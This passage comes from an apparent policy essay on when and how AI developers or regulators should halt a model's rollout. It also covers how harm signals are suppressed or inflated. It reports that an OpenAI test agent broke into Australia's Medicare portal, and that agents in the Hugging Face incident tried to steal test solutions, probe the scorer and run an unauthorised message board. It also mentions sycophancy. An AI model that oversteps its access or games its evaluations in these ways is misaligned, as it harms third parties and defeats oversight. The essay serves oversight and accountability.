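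The WHO removes judgement from reporting only for diseases that a laboratory can confirm and that would be disastrous to report late. An AI developer needs an equally decisive test for each entry on its list. "Theft of the model's weights" is usable if the logs would show a copy leaving the company. To make "loss of control" usable, the developer needs to describe what its staff would see, such as an agent running on a computer that nobody had assigned to it.

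An aggregation rule adds up small incidents that share a cause. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to assess computer incidents with the same root cause together. Gomez and colleagues list some of its thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours and a loss of more than €100,000. Suppose the assistant deletes client records at a hundred accounting firms, and each firm spends €2,000 restoring them. No single firm comes close to the financial threshold, but their combined loss of €200,000 exceeds it.

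Someone still has to notice that the hundred cases belong together, and the cause may be unknown at first. A developer could group cases by what happened, such as the same command in the same tool, and investigate the cause once a group reaches the threshold. The developer would need its own thresholds, though. DORA also counts an incident that affects more than 10% of users, but at the 1% stage of the assistant's rollout, that would mean more than 100,000 people with deleted files.

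For a standing harm, the developer can set a tolerance band, the range of rates that is normal for the product, as banks do for fraud losses. The Bank of England requires financial firms to define the point at which a disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers watch for abnormal changes in a harm's rate, severity or distribution, rather than for its presence.

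Suppose 0.07% of the assistant's weekly users normally show signs of psychosis or mania. At the 1% stage, that is 700 of 1 million users, and chance will usually keep the count between about 650 and 750. A limit of 800, or 0.08%, would rarely produce a false alarm. At full release, the normal count is 70,000, and chance would almost never push the rate above 0.071%. Even a trivial increase will then be statistically clear, so the developer has to decide how large an increase matters. A limit of 0.08% would allow up to 10,000 more people a week to show these signs.

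An overall band can also miss a change in who is affected. If teenagers are 5% of users and their rate doubles, the overall rate rises only from 0.07% to 0.0735%. The developer would need a separate band for teenagers to detect this.

During a staged rollout, the developer can compare the new version with the previous one, as OpenAI did when it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. This avoids having to decide what rate is normal, but small increases can accumulate. If the rule allows each version's rate of harm to be up to 15% higher than the last, ten 10% increases in a row would all pass, and the rate would end up 2.6 times as high. The developer should therefore also compare each version with a fixed baseline, such as the rate on a chosen date.

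### Matching the action to the evidence

The earlier formula for weighing a false halt against a late one gives a different answer for each action, because some actions result in much smaller losses than others. In this example, failing to act on a real harm results in a loss of 100 units.

| Action | Cost if the model was harmless | Chance of harm that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the rollout at its current stage | 1 | 1% |
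| Restrict a feature or a group of users | 5 | 5% |
| Roll back to the previous version | 10 | 9% |
| Withdraw the model without a replacement | 100 | 50% |

The table assumes that every action prevents the same amount of harm, but a freeze leaves current users of the new version exposed. If there is already good evidence of serious harm, the developer should roll back. Whether withdrawal is justified also depends on the size of the harm. If failing to act would cause 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, a 1% chance of that harm is enough to justify withdrawal.

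A restriction fails if the people causing the harm can get around it. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers break through a model's filters. The company considers limiting access to trusted customers but decides against it because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

Since a freeze does little harm, weak evidence can trigger one automatically while people review the signal. Stronger evidence should trigger a rollback without waiting for the review. A voluntary 2025 Chinese framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI has two similar levels. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a model approaching a "yellow line" calls for more protection and oversight, while crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on its development or release.

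A review also needs a deadline and a default action, or it can delay action indefinitely. OpenAI's rule for security alerts sets a 30-minute deadline and defaults to a pause. For a rollout, the developer could allow 72 hours for review and then roll back if the reviewers haven't explained the signal.

Agents are harder to halt than chatbots. If an agent is halfway through an accounting firm's payments when the developer rolls it back, the payments it has already ordered may still go through. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to other software, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and a halt at one can leave work running at another.

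The developer's plan for agents should therefore include cutting their access to tools, cancelling pending actions and saving the logs where no agent can alter them. The plan also needs a way to verify who is giving the order, or an attacker could shut down the service with a false one. Perez also suggests delaying irreversible steps, for example by holding transfers temporarily and keeping deleted files recoverable, which would make a late halt less damaging.

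### Who decides, and when the model can return

In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Everyone there had the authority to stop the escalator, but no one had been assigned to do it.

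O'Brien and colleagues recommend putting one team in charge of the process. They suggest a security operations centre, which typically works around the clock, monitors activity and escalates problems to senior staff. They also want developers to write the possibility of a halt into customers' contracts and to arrange fallbacks for customers who depend on the model. If the assistant's developer has done both, the person on duty at night has fewer reasons to hesitate before halting the rollout.

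The person who applies the halting rule should be able to freeze or roll back the assistant alone, without asking the team that launched it. Resuming exposes people to the model again, so it should require approval from people with no stake in the launch.

The conditions for restarting a rollout should depend on why it stopped. If reviewers find that the signal was false, perhaps because the software counted the same events twice, the rollout can continue from the stage it had reached. If the fault was real, the repaired model is effectively a new version and should go back to 1%.

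Suppose the faulty version doubled the rate of serious events, from 1 to 2 per million conversations. At the 1% stage, with 10 million conversations a week, the developer should see about 10 events in a week if the repair worked and about 20 if it failed. If the developer expands the release only after a week with 14 or fewer events, a failed repair will pass about 10% of the time and a successful one will be held back about 8% of the time. Waiting another week can cut the risk of passing a failed repair by at least half.

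When the problem is a dangerous ability or a broken safeguard, evidence that the repair worked has to come from testing. If 300 attempts to reproduce the problem all fail, the rule of three suggests that it now occurs in less than 1% of attempts. This estimate covers only the methods the testers tried, so some testers should be people who had no part in the repair. One measure O'Brien and colleagues list is a moratorium until an independent review approves the model's return.

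### A specimen rule for the assistant

The assistant's halting rule could begin with events that require action regardless of the counts. If reviewers confirm that the new version has given someone usable help with a biological weapon, or that someone has stolen its weights, the person on duty must act within 30 minutes. For weapons help, that person must block the topic and try the same request on the old version. If the old version refuses, the developer rolls back. If it gives the same help, the developer withdraws both versions unless the block holds against new attempts. For stolen weights, the developer must freeze the rollout, cut off the route the thief used and alert the authorities, because a rollback would not recover the copy.

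The rest of the rule covers the first week at the 1% stage, when the new version has 1 million users who hold ten conversations each. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Signal | Event | Exposure | Comparator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident counts | Serious event, such as a hospital stay, confirmed by reviewers who don't know the version | 10 million conversations | Old version in the same week, which predicts 10 | 15 events | Freeze and review |
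| | | | | 20 events | Roll back within 24 hours |
| Misuse reports | Confirmed fraud or similar misuse, found with the same classifier on both versions | 1 million users | Old version in the same week, which predicts 90 | 135 cases | Block the accounts and switch off the feature they used |
| | | | | 180 cases | Roll back |
| User complaints | Complaint about dangerous medical advice | 1 million users | Old version's rate, which predicts 10, and its share of all complaints | 20 complaints, and twice the old version's share | Freeze, read the conversations within 48 hours and add confirmed events to the incident count |
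| Measured distress | User showing signs of psychosis or mania | 1 million users | Old version, which predicts 700, and a fixed baseline | 800 people | Freeze and have clinicians compare the two versions' replies |
| Capability and behaviour findings | Agent exceeding its authority in a simulated task | 3,100 tasks for each version | Old version on the same tasks, which predicts 31 | 1.5 times the old version's count | Freeze, switch off the agent's tools and repeat the test with the usual safeguards on |

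Under this rule, complaints and measured distress can freeze the rollout but can't cause a rollback by themselves, because either can rise without any extra harm.

If the new version is no more harmful than the old one, there is still about an 8% chance of 15 or more serious events and about a 6% chance of tripping the test of agents. The other thresholds would almost never cause a false alarm. The rule would needlessly freeze about one in seven such releases in the first week, but needlessly roll back only about one in 300. If the new version doubles the rate of serious events, the chance of at least a freeze is about 90%, and the chance of a rollback is 53%.

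The freeze lets the developer collect more data before exposing anyone else. The sequential test described earlier can set the thresholds for later weeks. Under a six-week monitoring plan, the developer would roll back at the end of the second week if it had counted 34 or more events where the old rate predicted 20. A version that doubled the rate would have about an 85% chance of reaching that threshold. These calculations assume that reviewers hear about every case and that the two groups of users are alike, so in practice a developer would get more false alarms and miss more harms.

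None of the listed counts measures flattery, so OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would have passed every row unless the flattery also raised one of those counts. But a week at 1% might have been long enough to notice the problem without a threshold, since OpenAI's staff saw it after two days of feedback.

### What the law can require

A regulator might have to halt a model when its developer won't. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI in the US, Europe and Asia and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Some of those seven cover only narrow problems. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can't label its output as AI-generated.

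Only one binding provision in the survey covers general-purpose models like the assistant. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may act where it considers it "necessary and appropriate", so the provider can't know in advance what evidence would be enough.

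The EU's voluntary code of practice leaves a similar decision to companies. Each signatory commits to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it judges the systemic risks unacceptable. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger and finds it throughout the laws he surveyed.

Some countries have clearer triggers. Vietnam's AI law requires developers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies order a suspension or recall. A South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no institution exists to carry it out.

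Developers' own frameworks don't fill the gap, because most of their commitments concern whether to develop or release a model. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, provides for withholding a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but not for halting one already in use. Microsoft's 2022 general standard for AI products is more practical in that it requires teams to describe how they would roll a system back and how long the change would take to reach every user.

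In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a defined incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming.

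California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that bring back this shutdown requirement, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The resulting recommendations, released in November, include wider incident reporting, verified shutdown protocols and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

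California's proposed shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down, and the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order when the danger has passed and investigate afterwards.

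These conditions would answer some of Anthropic's complaints about the federal order against Fable 5, which came without published evidence or a statutory process. They would also make the power a last resort. Only the triggers on the specimen rule's unconditional list could plausibly meet the state's test, and a doubling of hospital stays would not. The developer, or a board with access to its data, would still have to handle harms less severe than a catastrophe.

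The proposals need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators, like those deciding whether to halt a rollout, can act too early or too late. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that acting too early could lock in ineffective rules, while waiting could leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first. But gathering evidence isn't enough in an emergency, and Perez points out that the law gives the office receiving incident reports no authority to interrupt a model.

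### Fixed triggers and a board's judgement

A DSMB may stop a trial before its stopping rule is met or continue after it is met, but earlier trials and vaccine programmes suggest that the freedom to stop early is more valuable. CAMERA2's board stopped the trial over kidney damage, for which it had no numerical threshold. The CDC suspended RotaShield although the reported cases alone showed no excess. A fixed rule would not have triggered either halt, and it would probably miss harms that an AI developer hasn't anticipated.

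In CAST, the board used its judgement and waited. An automatic rule would have stopped the drugs seven months sooner, though on incomplete figures. The board had reason to wait, because it needed evidence that would convince doctors elsewhere and because investigators can't easily restart a trial.

A developer has less reason to wait than a DSMB, since it can freeze a rollout and resume within days if, for example, it finds a counting error. Unlike a DSMB's members, the people deciding usually work for the company that will lose money from a halt. A developer should therefore let its staff halt a rollout on less evidence than the rule requires, but not let them continue past a trigger on their own authority. An override should require written reasons and the agreement of independent reviewers, and it should expire after a few days unless the reviewers renew it.

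Withdrawing the model without a replacement can hurt hospitals and emergency services that depend on it, so a person should make that decision unless a condition on the unconditional list has been met. Fallbacks should already be in place.

Binding triggers also give developers a reason to set thresholds so high that they are never reached. Drug companies have less room to do this, because regulators and ethics committees can examine a trial's protocol before the first patient joins. An AI developer could likewise submit its halting rule to outside reviewers before a rollout, along with the expected number of false halts and the number of people a real harm would reach before the rule halted the rollout.

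## How developers can suppress or delay harm signals

A halting rule works only if the evidence reaches the people who apply it. Most of that evidence comes from the developer, which loses money if it halts. Outside reviewers can check the thresholds before a rollout, but that doesn't help if 15 serious events should freeze the release and the developer records only 14 of the 15 that occurred.

### When silence pays

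A firm gains by hiding a harm signal when:

hL > qP

Here h is the chance that disclosing the signal leads to a halt, L is the cost of the halt, q is the chance that outsiders discover an undisclosed signal, and P is everything the firm loses if they do.

Suppose the developer of an AI assistant finds a worrying signal. If it discloses the signal, there is a 50% chance of a halt that would cost $200 million, so disclosure costs $100 million on average. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that somebody finds out. The developer would then face the same halt, plus $100 million in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Silence costs $60 million on average, so hiding the signal saves the developer an average of $40 million.

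Suppose a regulator imposes a stricter halting rule, under which the same signal leads to a halt 90% of the time. Disclosing the signal then costs the developer $180 million, while staying silent still costs $60 million, so the developer saves $120 million by staying silent, three times as much as before. To remove that incentive, the regulator would have to raise the chance of discovery from 20% to 60%, or raise the fines and other losses from $100 million to $700 million. Tightening the rule without doing either could leave the public with less information.

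Fines alone are unlikely to close the gap. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would raise P in this example only from $300 million to $301 million.

Few managers would make this calculation explicitly, and many would report the signal regardless of the result. The person deciding also has a career to consider, and may fear blame for a failed launch more than a lawsuit years later.

### From not looking to withholding

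A developer can subtly suppress a harm signal by never collecting it. X left Grok out of its annual risk reports to the EU, so it had no assessment of Grok when the sexualised images appeared. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company can avoid triggering the deadline by not searching its logs. Outsiders usually can't tell whether such a company was careless or deliberately avoided looking.

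A company that collects data on harm can still limit which events it counts. In November 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a trial comparing Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The article's figures correspond to 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, but 20 had occurred on Vioxx. Merck had stopped counting heart problems about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, which it hoped Vioxx would reduce, and the other three heart attacks came after the earlier date.

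Merck's defense was that it had set the cut-off in advance. But in December 2005 the journal's editors wrote that, according to a memorandum subpoenaed by lawyers suing the company, at least two authors had known about the three cases four and a half months before publication. The published figures of 17 against 4 already gave readers reason to worry, so the omission alone probably didn't keep the drug on the market. Merck sold about $2.5 billion of Vioxx a year until it withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. It later agreed to pay $4.85 billion, or about two years' sales, to settle most of the US lawsuits.

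A company can also count an event but grade it as less serious. US rules require medical device makers to tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably contribute to one if it happened again. Philips staff had to apply that test to complaints about its breathing machines, whose sound-damping foam could break down into particles and gases that patients might inhale. According to the FDA, Philips sent it 30 reports linked to the foam between 2011 and April 2021, none of which described an injury or death.

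After Philips announced a recall in June 2021, FDA inspectors searched its complaint files back to 2008 for words such as "foam", "particles" and "black", and found more than 222,000 matches. Many of those complaints must have concerned something else. But the inspectors also found at least 14 internal assessments or test reports, dated from April 2016 to January 2021, in which the company noted concerns about the foam or its emissions. By early 2024 the FDA had received more than 116,000 reports since April 2021, including 561 that mentioned a death. Those reports don't establish that the foam killed anyone, and publicity certainly encouraged people to file them. But publicity alone is a poor explanation for a rise from 30 reports to 116,000 when the company already had the complaints on file.

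Developers can also keep evidence private by having their lawyers commission the review of an incident. The company can then often refuse to disclose what the reviewers told the lawyers. This privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a court can still order the company to hand over its logs if someone knows to ask for them. In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that tobacco companies had abused the privilege to conceal research on smoking.

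Late reporting is cruder, because the developer knows about the event and will eventually admit it. During a staged rollout, reporting late can do as much damage as not reporting at all. If a developer waits three weeks to disclose a signal from the 1% stage, every user may already have the new version, leaving no comparison group to confirm the signal.

The crudest way to suppress a harm signal is to withhold the most important fact. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. California's Department of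 Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Both sums were trivial compared with the cost of losing its permits. Such penalties would deter concealment only if companies expected to lose their permits for it as well.

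### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing a model that it didn't plan to release. It gave the model research questions to answer from public sources. One was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had trouble finding the figure, got into the non-public part of Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and ran commands and wrote files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

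OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
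| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it |

OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. At least 29 of those days came after OpenAI had documented the incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

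The extra time did not produce a better report. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement in late September listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. In between, officials told their minister that the incident was "low impact" and repeated the assurance about credentials. The government initially graded the breach's severity partly from an account supplied by the company responsible for it.

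The documents don't show that OpenAI was trying to hide the breach. It emailed the victim, which a company bent on concealment wouldn't have done, and it offered to brief the agency's security team. But the delay would have affected an outside decision-maker much as concealment would. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three weeks after it documented the Medicare incident and a week before it told Australia. Nothing public connects the portal to that model, but a board deciding whether to halt Astra's rollout would still have wanted to know that another of the company's agents had broken into a government system.

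OpenAI's reporting policy also allowed for delay. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour along with six cases, and the Medicare portal did not appear to be among them. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons. Publishing a flaw before the victim has repaired it invites other attackers, which is a reason to delay the public announcement but not to delay warning the victim privately.

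The victim also had an interest in controlling the news. Information Age quotes a Services Australia executive who planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A regulator therefore can't rely on victims to disclose what a developer leaves out, especially when they are embarrassed about their own security.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and concluded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By then, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, so it could report quickly once it had decided to.

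### A first account and its correction

A company's first account of an incident can also be unintentionally wrong. OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and that the models were trying to steal the test's solutions. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) added that METR and Redwood Research would independently assess the models' behaviour.

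The finding that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer changes what a developer should fix. Restricting access to the answers would have been a sensible response to the first account, but it would have left the agents' unauthorised message board in place.

The investigators worked under tight limits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. The Medicare intrusion had happened almost three weeks before that period. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from exceptions they noted.

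### What competition adds

Competition raises the cost of a halt, because customers who leave may not come back. If rivals' gains doubled the cost of a halt in the earlier example to $400 million, disclosure would cost the developer an average of $200 million and silence would cost an average of $100 million. Staying silent would then save $100 million instead of $40 million, even though the halting rule, the chance of discovery and the fines were unchanged.

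Secrecy also weakens promises that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's second commitment to delay applies only if the company has strong evidence about its competitors' protections, which it is unlikely to have if they hide their harm signals. Each company can then cite the others' lack of disclosure as a reason to continue.

In July 2026, according to Perez, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to slow automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed coordinated checkpoints in September. If a pause applied to every company, each would lose fewer customers to competitors, but Perez notes that these proposals concern the pace of development and don't settle who may stop a system already in use. A company that halted its own model because of a fault would still lose customers to competitors.

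### Raising the chance of discovery

One remedy is to give an independent party the data before anyone knows whether the results are favourable. CAST's coordinating centre had this role, and its staff raised the alarm between scheduled board meetings. The assistant's developer could send an outside statistician each version's exposure and graded events every day, without the conversations. The developer could then no longer change last week's count unnoticed, though it could still fail to record an event.

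Outsiders who receive harm data also need a duty to disclose it. Merck reported the three missing heart attacks to the FDA in October 2000, before the article appeared, and the agency made them public in a review early the next year. But the journal's editors assumed for almost five years that the authors had learned of them too late to include them.

Audits can catch events that a developer has downgraded. In the earlier example, the new version had 20 serious events and 900 minor ones in its first week. If staff reclassified six of the serious events as minor, 14 would remain, one fewer than the 15 needed to freeze the rollout. An auditor who regraded a random 300 of the 906 events now labeled minor would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the six. An audit can't find harms the developer never recorded, and an auditor the developer hires and can replace has a reason to be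 lenient.

Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement. An evaluator who works there every day could notice that a team had stopped looking for a problem, which no audit of reported cases would reveal. The METR investigation suggests that the terms should include access to logs from any period, no fixed end date, and freedom to tell a regulator without the company's approval. Otherwise the company could end the arrangement just when the evaluator found something. Perez would make access to this evidence legally enforceable.

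Employees are often the first to know about a harm signal. Suppose 30 people know about one, and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it to an outsider. The chance that at least one does is 60%, which is what was needed to cancel the reward for silence under the stricter halting rule. If only five of them feel safe enough to consider reporting, the chance is 14%. The calculation overstates the chance for large groups, because people who share a workplace don't decide independently. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, and each could assume that somebody else had told the regulators.

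SB 53 protects some whistleblowers from retaliation, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The special protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who finds a problem may not be covered. The employee's report must also concern a danger tied to catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised these limits and the weak remedies for employees who suffer retaliation.

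Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation Encode co-sponsored SB 53, defended the bill's narrow eligibility for whistleblower protections, telling the San Francisco Public Press that wide eligibility would let more people use them unfairly and that the companies had legitimate trade secrets. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* goes further, arguing that California already protected whistleblowers well and that the bill's additions have serious side effects.

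Existing law fills part of the gap. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53's reporting duties are binding, so any employee who reports a breach is protected. An employee who reports something dangerous that breaks no rule remains exposed. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to warn Australia in August 2026 would have been in roughly that position. The intrusion had killed nobody and probably didn't count as a critical safety incident, and a foreign government isn't among the recipients SB 53 lists for protected disclosures.

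### Penalties for lateness and protection for candour

A fixed fine does little to deter delay, because a company that has missed the deadline pays nothing extra for waiting another month. Suppose a halt would cost the developer $5 million a day and there is a 20% chance that a regulator discovers the delay. A daily penalty would have to exceed $25 million to make waiting unprofitable. If discovery were certain, just over $5 million would be enough, so better detection lets a regulator use smaller fines.

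Australia had no law that clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that notification was at their discretion and said they would welcome a legal duty to report. In November the government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent a model's harmful conduct. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and hasn't announced how quickly companies would have to report.

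A tight deadline will produce more mistaken first reports, so the law should let a company correct an honest error without punishment. It should still punish a company that leaves out something it already knew, as Cruise did.

Aviation goes further and protects people who report safety problems. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in 1976 by setting up a confidential reporting system run by NASA, so that pilots wouldn't have to confess to the agency that could punish them.

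NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports before sharing them. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, even if the FAA learns of it another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot can't use it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. The system has collected more than two million reports, and it is mainly useful for finding hazards before they cause deaths.

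Australia plans a version of this exchange, in which companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But a company's largest cost from reporting is usually the halt, and a regulator can't waive that without defeating the purpose of the report. In the first example, disclosure costs $100 million even with no fine, compared with $60 million for silence.

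Offering immunity in exchange for reports should work better for individuals. An engineer who misconfigured a test environment fears losing a job or a reputation, and bears little of the $200 million. A confidential channel to an outside body, with immunity for honest mistakes reported within ten days, would remove much of that fear while leaving the regulator free to halt the model.

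## How harm signals can be inflated or gamed

A rule that lets complaints halt an AI model's rollout can be misused, much like an escalator's stop button, which anyone can press without a good reason. Perez points out that an unnecessary escalator stop can itself injure riders. People who want the rollout frozen have a reason to produce complaints, and people who want it to continue have a reason to lower the complaint figure, which they can do without hiding any cases.

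### Who could gain from a false alarm

Exaggerated harm signals could help a competitor win customers while a rival's model is unavailable. Lawyers suing a developer seem to have a stronger case when reports of harm pile up, and campaigners may get more attention by exaggerating a danger. A government could use a safety finding to favour a domestic company. Even the developer can benefit, because calling a model too dangerous to release widely can make it sound worth investing in.

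These motives don't show that anyone has acted on them. The signals behind the best-known AI halts were real. Grok produced the images, GPT-4o flattered people, and Anthropic had to train a classifier to block the bypass behind the Fable 5 order.

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, deliberately inflated a harm signal in a paper in *The Lancet*. The paper covered 12 children and suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers were paying him, and he had applied for a patent on a possible rival vaccine. The journalist Brian Deer later showed that the paper misreported the children's medical histories. *The Lancet* retracted it in 2010, and the General Medical Council struck Wakefield off the medical register.

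A campaign against the assistant could take much less effort. Under the specimen rule, the developer freezes the rollout if complaints about dangerous medical advice from the new version's 1 million users reach 20 in a week and their share is twice the old version's. About 10 such complaints a week are normal, so 11 false ones would be enough to trigger a freeze.

Random assignment makes this harder. If campaigners can't tell which version they have, they need about 1,100 accounts to get 11 on the new version. The other 1,089 would complain about the old version, so the complaint rate would rise from 10 to 21 per million for both versions. The protection fails if the new version has a recognisable style or if the developer lets users choose it.

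Dai and colleagues point out that crowds already flood products with bad reviews. They also describe a milder problem, in which some of the posts about GPT-4o's flattery came from users who were trying to get an outrageous reply. Those replies were real, but they don't show how often the model flattered people who weren't provoking it.

### Lawyers and drug reports

Lawsuits can distort a harm signal even if every report is true. Qi, Qiu and colleagues searched 20.7 million reports to the FDA for drugs linked to osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue (*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, 2026). One was tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that had drawn mass lawsuits over bone and kidney damage. Its reporting odds ratio, a measure similar to the PRR, was 158, where 1 would mean no excess. Lawyers had filed 5,937 of the 7,027 reports. Health professionals had filed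 148, and in their reports the ratio was 6.3.

Reports from Canada and Japan, where the researchers found fewer signs of lawyers recruiting cases, gave ratios of 6.2 and 10.5, although the Canadian figure is based on three cases. Many of the American clients probably did have bone damage. But lawyers look for people who both took the drug and developed the disease, so their reports can't show whether the two occur together more often than by chance.

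Heavy reporting on a few drugs also made others look safer. Qi and colleagues included 34 drugs with no plausible link to osteonecrosis, whose ratios should have been close to 1, but the median was 0.16. When the researchers removed the reports on the dominant drugs, including the HIV drugs involved in lawsuits, the remaining ratios rose about 2.35-fold. In the same way, a campaign about one of the assistant's faults could hide another by lowering its PRR.

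The acne drug isotretinoin shows how a harm signal can mislead doctors. In *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found 5,278 FDA reports of inflammatory bowel disease, with a reporting odds ratio of 579. They suspected that lawsuits had prompted many of the reports, based on their timing and the types of people who filed them. According to *Acne therapy with isotretinoin is well tolerated*, large studies have since found no meaningful link, but doctors still hesitate to prescribe the drug to people with bowel disease.

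Ignoring lawyers' reports would be a mistake, though, because a surge of them can accompany a real harm as well as a false one. Patients also sued over Vioxx, which did cause heart attacks. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* identified 20 very serious reactions to 15 drugs and one device, for which companies paid $38.4 billion in settlements to about 754,000 people.

### Reports that follow the news

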